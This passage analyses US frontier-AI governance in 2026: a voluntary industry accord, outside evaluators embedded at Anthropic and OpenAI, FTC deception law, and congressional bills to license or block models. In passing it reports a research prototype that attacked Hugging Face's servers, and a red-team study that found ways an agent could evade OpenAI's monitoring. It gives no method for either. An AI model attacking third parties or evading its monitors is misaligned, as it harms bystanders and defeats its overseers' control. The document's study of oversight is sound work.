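Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, had also joined the 2023 commitments. The 2023 text covered many more topics, including watermarks, bug bounties, the protection of model weights and research on discrimination, none of which appears in the accord's four layers. Most of the 2023 promises concerned what a company would do to or for a model, such as testing or describing it, whereas the accord mostly concerns how the company supervises itself.

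The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect. In 2023, companies promised that outsiders would red-team major new models. Under the accord, an auditor must assess whether a company's controls work, including during training, even if no model is released. The audit could therefore cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The accord requires less public disclosure than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Under the four layers, reports go to the board. Companies must announce their processes and roadmaps by the December deadlines, but the public might never hear of serious faults that an auditor finds.

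| | 2023 commitments | June 2026 review | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The White House, with the companies | Federal agencies, in classified benchmarks | Each company, with shared practices to follow |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The government, if the developer agrees | The company's own team, its board and an auditor it hires |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No penalty for declining | No stated penalty |
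| Can anyone stop a release? | Only the company | Not under this order, though officials restricted two models in June by other means | Only the company |

The second row shows the clearest change since 2023. The value of that change depends on the auditors, and two companies had already given some auditors access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that US regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

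METR has less power than bank examiners, whom a bank cannot send away and whose regulator can order changes. METR cannot order changes, and no law stops Anthropic from ending its access. But METR can publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Agreeing on a scope in advance makes sense for a small team with limited time, but problems outside that scope may go unreported.

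METR had already shown at OpenAI what such access can uncover. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who only read OpenAI's policies would probably have missed both problems.

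### What METR found about the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress because, if AI does more of the research, models' abilities could grow faster than a company can build safeguards for them. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and, on 5 November, published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather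 than on what we have observed from current models".

METR, an outside evaluator, had publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own risks, with Anthropic's cooperation. No earlier voluntary commitment had produced anything quite like this. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning very far, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that the details could help other developers speed up too.

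That is a respectable reason, and the information might well be dangerous in a competitor's hands, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything important about its research. Readers have METR's assurance that the evidence supports the estimate, which is better than having only Anthropic's. A government inspector bound to secrecy could have seen the full record and acted on it.

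The August report also matters for the accord. If METR is right, Anthropic's own process let through a risk report that was too reassuring, even though Anthropic scored higher than any other company in the Future of Life Institute's gradings. The accord's internal teams may make similar mistakes, and the outside auditor will be useful only if it can report such mistakes publicly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

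Three dismissals at OpenAI drew a lot of attention because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

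The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

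The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company had not cleared. The dispute does show that OpenAI and its own safety staff disagreed about what an employee could tell METR. Written rules on this would protect researchers from guessing wrong and make it harder for a company to punish candour as carelessness. Staff have little else to rely on, as California's new whistleblower protections do not cover what an employee tells an independent evaluator.

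OpenAI still named METR as one of its embedded assessors about five weeks later. It is harder to tell from outside whether staff will speak to those assessors as freely as before.

### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who behave reasonably and to affect their choices. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any law required the promise.

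The FTC has applied this to voluntary schemes before. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could choose to join Safe Harbor, a programme for handling Europeans' personal data. A company that advertised its membership after letting it lapse, or while breaking the programme's rules, was making a false claim, and the FTC brought dozens of such cases.

Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, tells hospitals that an outside auditor checks the controls on all its models, when the auditor has seen only half of them. A hospital that chose Tamarack for its safety record has been misled about something that mattered to the purchase, and the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Suppose instead that Tamarack told the White House it would "aim" to hold a board meeting by 31 January, and the board met in March. Tamarack could say it had aimed for that date and missed it, and few customers would have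 bought anything because of the meeting.

The remedy is slow for a first offence. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order. Those fines can be large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

Deception law also protects customers better than bystanders such as Hugging Face, which lost control of its servers, but not because it had believed OpenAI's marketing. The ban on unfair practices may fit such harm better, since it covers conduct that causes substantial injury people could not reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury.

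The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early December the agency had not announced a case against either company.

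On the day of the signing, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. As a member of the task force, Ferguson now helps to obtain the companies' promises, and he also leads the FTC, which could sue the companies for misrepresenting how they keep them. His two roles could make the promises more credible, but they could also make the FTC reluctant to discredit an accord that its chairman oversees.

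### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki have called for developers to coordinate on the pace of development or on limits to capabilities, so that AI's abilities do not grow faster than the means of controlling them. The accord includes no such coordination; the companies agreed only to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. After the signing, Amodei said that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were "still under discussion".

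Competition law is one reason companies hesitate to coordinate a slowdown on their own. Rivals that agree to delay better products may be restricting output, which US antitrust law often forbids. Encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity merely because government employees had known of their scheme or quietly approved it. A coordinated slowdown would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it.

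The companies would also need to agree on what to measure. Training computation is the obvious choice because laws already use it, but it would miss gains from better algorithms. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these gains have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap might slow the work that produces better algorithms, but it would not reliably limit the ability of any single model.

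Direct measurement of capabilities raises the difficulty that METR met at Anthropic. Each company would have to believe that the others were holding back, but the best evidence of a developer's pace may be information it will not show its rivals. An evaluator that several companies trust could see the evidence for all of them and report only whether each was within the limit. METR already works inside two of the six signatories, but no arrangement announced with the accord gives it such a role at Google or Meta. None of the accord's terms would bind a Chinese developer.

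### Support and criticism

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. His view has some merit. The single-page accord came within weeks of a run of alarming incidents and got Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI, which had signed only one chapter, to accept outside auditors. A company can also change an auditing practice that does not work far more easily than Congress can amend a law.

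Shortly before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had argued the opposite. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, is concerned with making AI companies decide in the public interest. The accord leaves those decisions with the companies, whose boards can release a model even after an auditor tells them it is dangerous.

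After the signing, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives developers to make unsafe decisions at the public's expense. Team Human, a public movement, has taken up the last point and demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Experience in other industries supports the critics' view that the accord is not enough, and gives some support to Londoño's view that it is worth having. Audits of management practices did little for American chemical plants, while nuclear inspections, which were backed by a regulator, seem to have worked better. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic is similar in depth to the nuclear inspections, but the accord does not require auditors to have anything like METR's access, and no regulator backs it.

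A voluntary accord can delay legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology and that consensus was "elusive". By then, several members of Congress had begun writing their own bills.

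## Proposals in Congress to let the government block a model

The White House accord leaves each company free to release a model that its own auditor considers dangerous. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to change that: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

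Under state disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, a large developer can release a model regardless of its test results, unless the developer's own framework forbids it. A blocking power lets an official stop the release, but the release goes ahead if nobody acts. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model until the regulator approves it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff or unsure of the evidence, because it may then hesitate to act.

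CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI safety summit, before the US government turned against regulation. After states passed their laws, advocates again argued for going beyond disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with California's law by declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk it thinks unimportant. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

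### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, after Amodei concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that disclosure was no longer enough. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities may eventually work better, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

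Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a report on how much of each risk remained after safeguards. It would cover all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The public version should let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the evidence. Anthropic's own experience suggests this is hard, since in November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's pace of research.

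Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. The developer could stop the evaluator from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the developer.

A developer could still look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. The problem already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies' safety claims still rest on their own tests or on vendors they choose.

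The framework is weaker on incident reporting. It would require reports of stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, but of loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after Anthropic published the framework, might not have met that definition.

### When the agency could act

Under the framework, a government agency could act against a developer in four situations:

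- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found that models in use pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Separate fines for skipping an evaluation or failing to report an incident would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue, so they could far exceed California's $1 million maximum.

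Anthropic offers several limits on the agency's power that lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could appeal through a fast court process. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model, officials could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified or had been rushed. This option would therefore depend more on the quality of the evaluators than on the knowledge of the officials.

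Anthropic's framework is less strict about timing than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft has to pass its tests before it carries passengers. In the framework, the finding of significant risk concerns models "as deployed", and the ordinary ban applies to the developer's next models. A company could release a dangerous model in January and hear from the agency only after an evaluator's review in the spring.

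### The FRONTIER Act of July

In the same month as Anthropic's framework, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards, enforced by penalties and court orders, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. On 23 July they introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between the draft and the bill fast for Congress on any subject.

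The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, divided the developers it covered into two tiers. A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and over $50 million of revenue in the previous three years, would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and over $5 billion of revenue, would also need an assessment by an "independent verification organization". The Commerce Department would license these organisations after approving their methods.

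An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, which matters when the companies they assess are also their customers.

Under the bill's unusual definition of adequate safeguards, a model passed if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model that would probably bring $40 billion of benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected damage would be $10 billion. The same model might fail under a fixed limit on the chance of disaster, however useful it was.

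The July text also used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and let officials raise that number but not lower it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than that, so the bill might have left them out. As algorithms improve, capable models will need less computation, and a threshold that can only rise will miss more of them.

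Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, negotiators from both parties were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

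### The three proposals in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. He had written in September that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December.

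| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revision of a July House bill; not law | Senate bill; not law | Discussion draft; not law |
| Who sets safety standards? | No binding federal standards | The regulator, through its approvals | The government |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
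| When can a release be stopped? | When the government blocks a dangerous model | Until the regulator approves it | When the model misses the standards or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| Liability | No new rule reported | No new rule reported | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

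Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. It would let CAISI, the government office that now tests models by agreement, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the computing power and other inputs that go into them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

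The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Frontier developers release new versions of their models every few months, so several generations could come out before the first government test.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined her revised bill.

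### One failed test under each bill

Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, is large enough for all three bills to cover it and wants to launch a new model next week. Testers find that the model helps beginners complete a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. Tamarack's filters catch most such requests, but the testers get around them in two days.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would find the problem, but there would be no federal safety standard for the result to breach. Tamarack could launch unless officials blocked the model. They would have to act within a week and be ready to explain why the result was bad enough to justify blocking it.

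Under the MONITOR Act, Tamarack could not launch without approval. The regulator could ask for better filters and a new test, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime. A safe model would also have to wait if the regulator had a backlog.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before Tamarack's own staff could use it. If the result fell short of the government's standard, Tamarack would have to improve the safeguards first. The Commerce Secretary could separately block the release.

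The liability rule would help some victims more than others. It covers actions that a developer did not intend its model to take, so it would help a company like Hugging Face whose servers a model attacked on its own. If a terrorist used Tamarack's model to make a virus, the terrorist would have done the harm with the model's help. A victim might then have to sue under ordinary negligence law, where it is difficult to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm.

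### The draft bill that leaked from Anthropic

On 16 October Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

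An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but the draft was weaker in important respects. The framework let the agency act on an evaluator's finding of "significant" risk, while the draft required "imminent" risk, which is much harder to show. Tamarack's failed test shows that its model could help someone make a virus, but not that anyone is about to do so.

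The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and had to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

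Hashim compared the draft with the July version of FRONTIER and found it much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research.

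The requirement to go to court is easier to defend than the rest. US regulators often need a judge to stop a company, as the Federal Trade Commission does to halt a merger during a legal challenge. Anthropic had reason to want an independent check after the government's abrupt order against its models in June. But a court told to defer to neither officials nor evaluators would have to reach its own judgment on the biology, possibly within days.

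Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state rules. Congress can also declare that only federal law governs a subject. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If a federal law required only published safety frameworks, Illinois could keep its compulsory audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

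The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on frontier development for three years. The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's leaked draft would have displaced the laws of California, New York and Illinois but left in place rules on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress first passed rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework.

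Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of requirements. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the June draft as a compromise that sets one federal baseline for developing frontier models while states largely keep their authority over how people use AI. Obernolte and Trahan also argued for a national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

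So far, the burden of complying with different state laws seems modest. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests, or if one state approved a model that another had blocked. That risk is a good reason to override state licensing decisions once a federal licence exists, but a weaker reason to remove state disclosure rules before then.

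Opponents worry that Congress will pass a weak law and then leave it alone. An advocate named Carson argued in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum. He credited state lawmakers with protecting people from technology companies for twenty years while Congress stalled. Bullock argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

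By December, the opponents were prevailing, since all three main bills preserve stronger state laws. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for her state (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The concession may lose votes, because a single national rule was one of the main things a federal law could offer the industry.

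### Costs for smaller rivals

Critics of licensing expect it to protect today's largest companies. If outside tests and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.2% for one that earns $10 billion. Waiting for approval also hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

The bills' supporters can reply that startups fall below the thresholds. In July, FRONTIER's two tiers also reserved the most expensive assessments for developers that had spent at least $10 billion. These limits protect startups but not a growing company about to cross a threshold. A common fund, with developers contributing in proportion to revenue, would reduce this problem and make evaluators less dependent on any one customer.

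A small developer can also build a dangerous model, and exempting the developer would leave that model outside the rules. Lawmakers cannot fully avoid both problems while company size determines who must comply.

### Whether officials would know enough

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on CAISI to check frontier models and on private assessors to do much of the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that this check would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The private assessors would also have to build their capacity from scratch. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

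Britain's AISI supports that argument because it has hired people able to test the best models. The EU's AI Office, with 36 people in its unit for advanced models, shows that a regulator can still be short of staff. The SAFE AI Act would depend most on government expertise, since its evaluators would work inside every covered company. FRONTIER and MONITOR would need fewer government testers, but officials would still have to recognise when an evaluation they received was poor.

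OpenAI's blueprint would also hold developers liable for severe harms, without a general exemption for companies that follow the rules. The institute considers liability essential to making the other duties matter but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle. Lawmakers would still have to decide what a victim must prove.

### What happens when a test is wrong

For some risks, no test can yet show with confidence whether a model is safe, so a regulator that must approve each release will block some safe models and approve some unsafe ones.

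Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, it would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. If the government blocked every flagged model, about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. The test would also miss an average of one dangerous model in every 200 tested.

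An appeal with a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the number of safe models blocked from 9.5 to about 1, but it would also raise the number of dangerous models released from 0.5 to nearly 1. In this example, the appeal is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does less than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The regulator could reasonably accept many false alarms for a model that might help cause a pandemic, but probably should not for one whose worst likely failure is a few days of disrupted services.

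Limits on the pace of development would face the same measurement problems as a voluntary slowdown. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit inputs such as computing power, which are easier to measure than abilities, but better algorithms could still make models more capable within such a limit.

### Political misuse of the power

An administration could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked or to help a favoured rival. The June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives companies reason to worry about this, although officials issued it without relying on any of these bills.

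A new law could at least set limits on such orders. Jacobs's office says the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act is targeted at serious and immediate dangers, and promises due process.

The bill's schedule weakens that assurance. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would receive the emergency power long before most of the standards were in force. For up to 18 months, the Secretary could order a company to halt before the government had a full set of tests the company could pass to have the order lifted. Congress could reduce this problem by making early emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed them.

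### Foreign models and models anyone can download

The bills share a weakness with Amodei's plan, because a US regulator cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded and has little influence over foreign developers. Strict US rules could even push customers towards downloadable or foreign models.

The regulator cannot act effectively after a US company releases a model's weights, which is an argument for making the decision before release. The July version of FRONTIER treated releasing the weights as a change that could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the company already offered the model as a service.

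Overseeing foreign models requires cooperation between governments. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis suggested in early 2025 that an international body could monitor unsafe AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Training runs would be harder to find than reactors, and the United States and China would both have to let inspectors in.

Anthropic's framework therefore also recommends that governments prepare for attacks that licensing will not prevent, with disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These take years to build, so the work would have to start well before a dangerous model was freely available.
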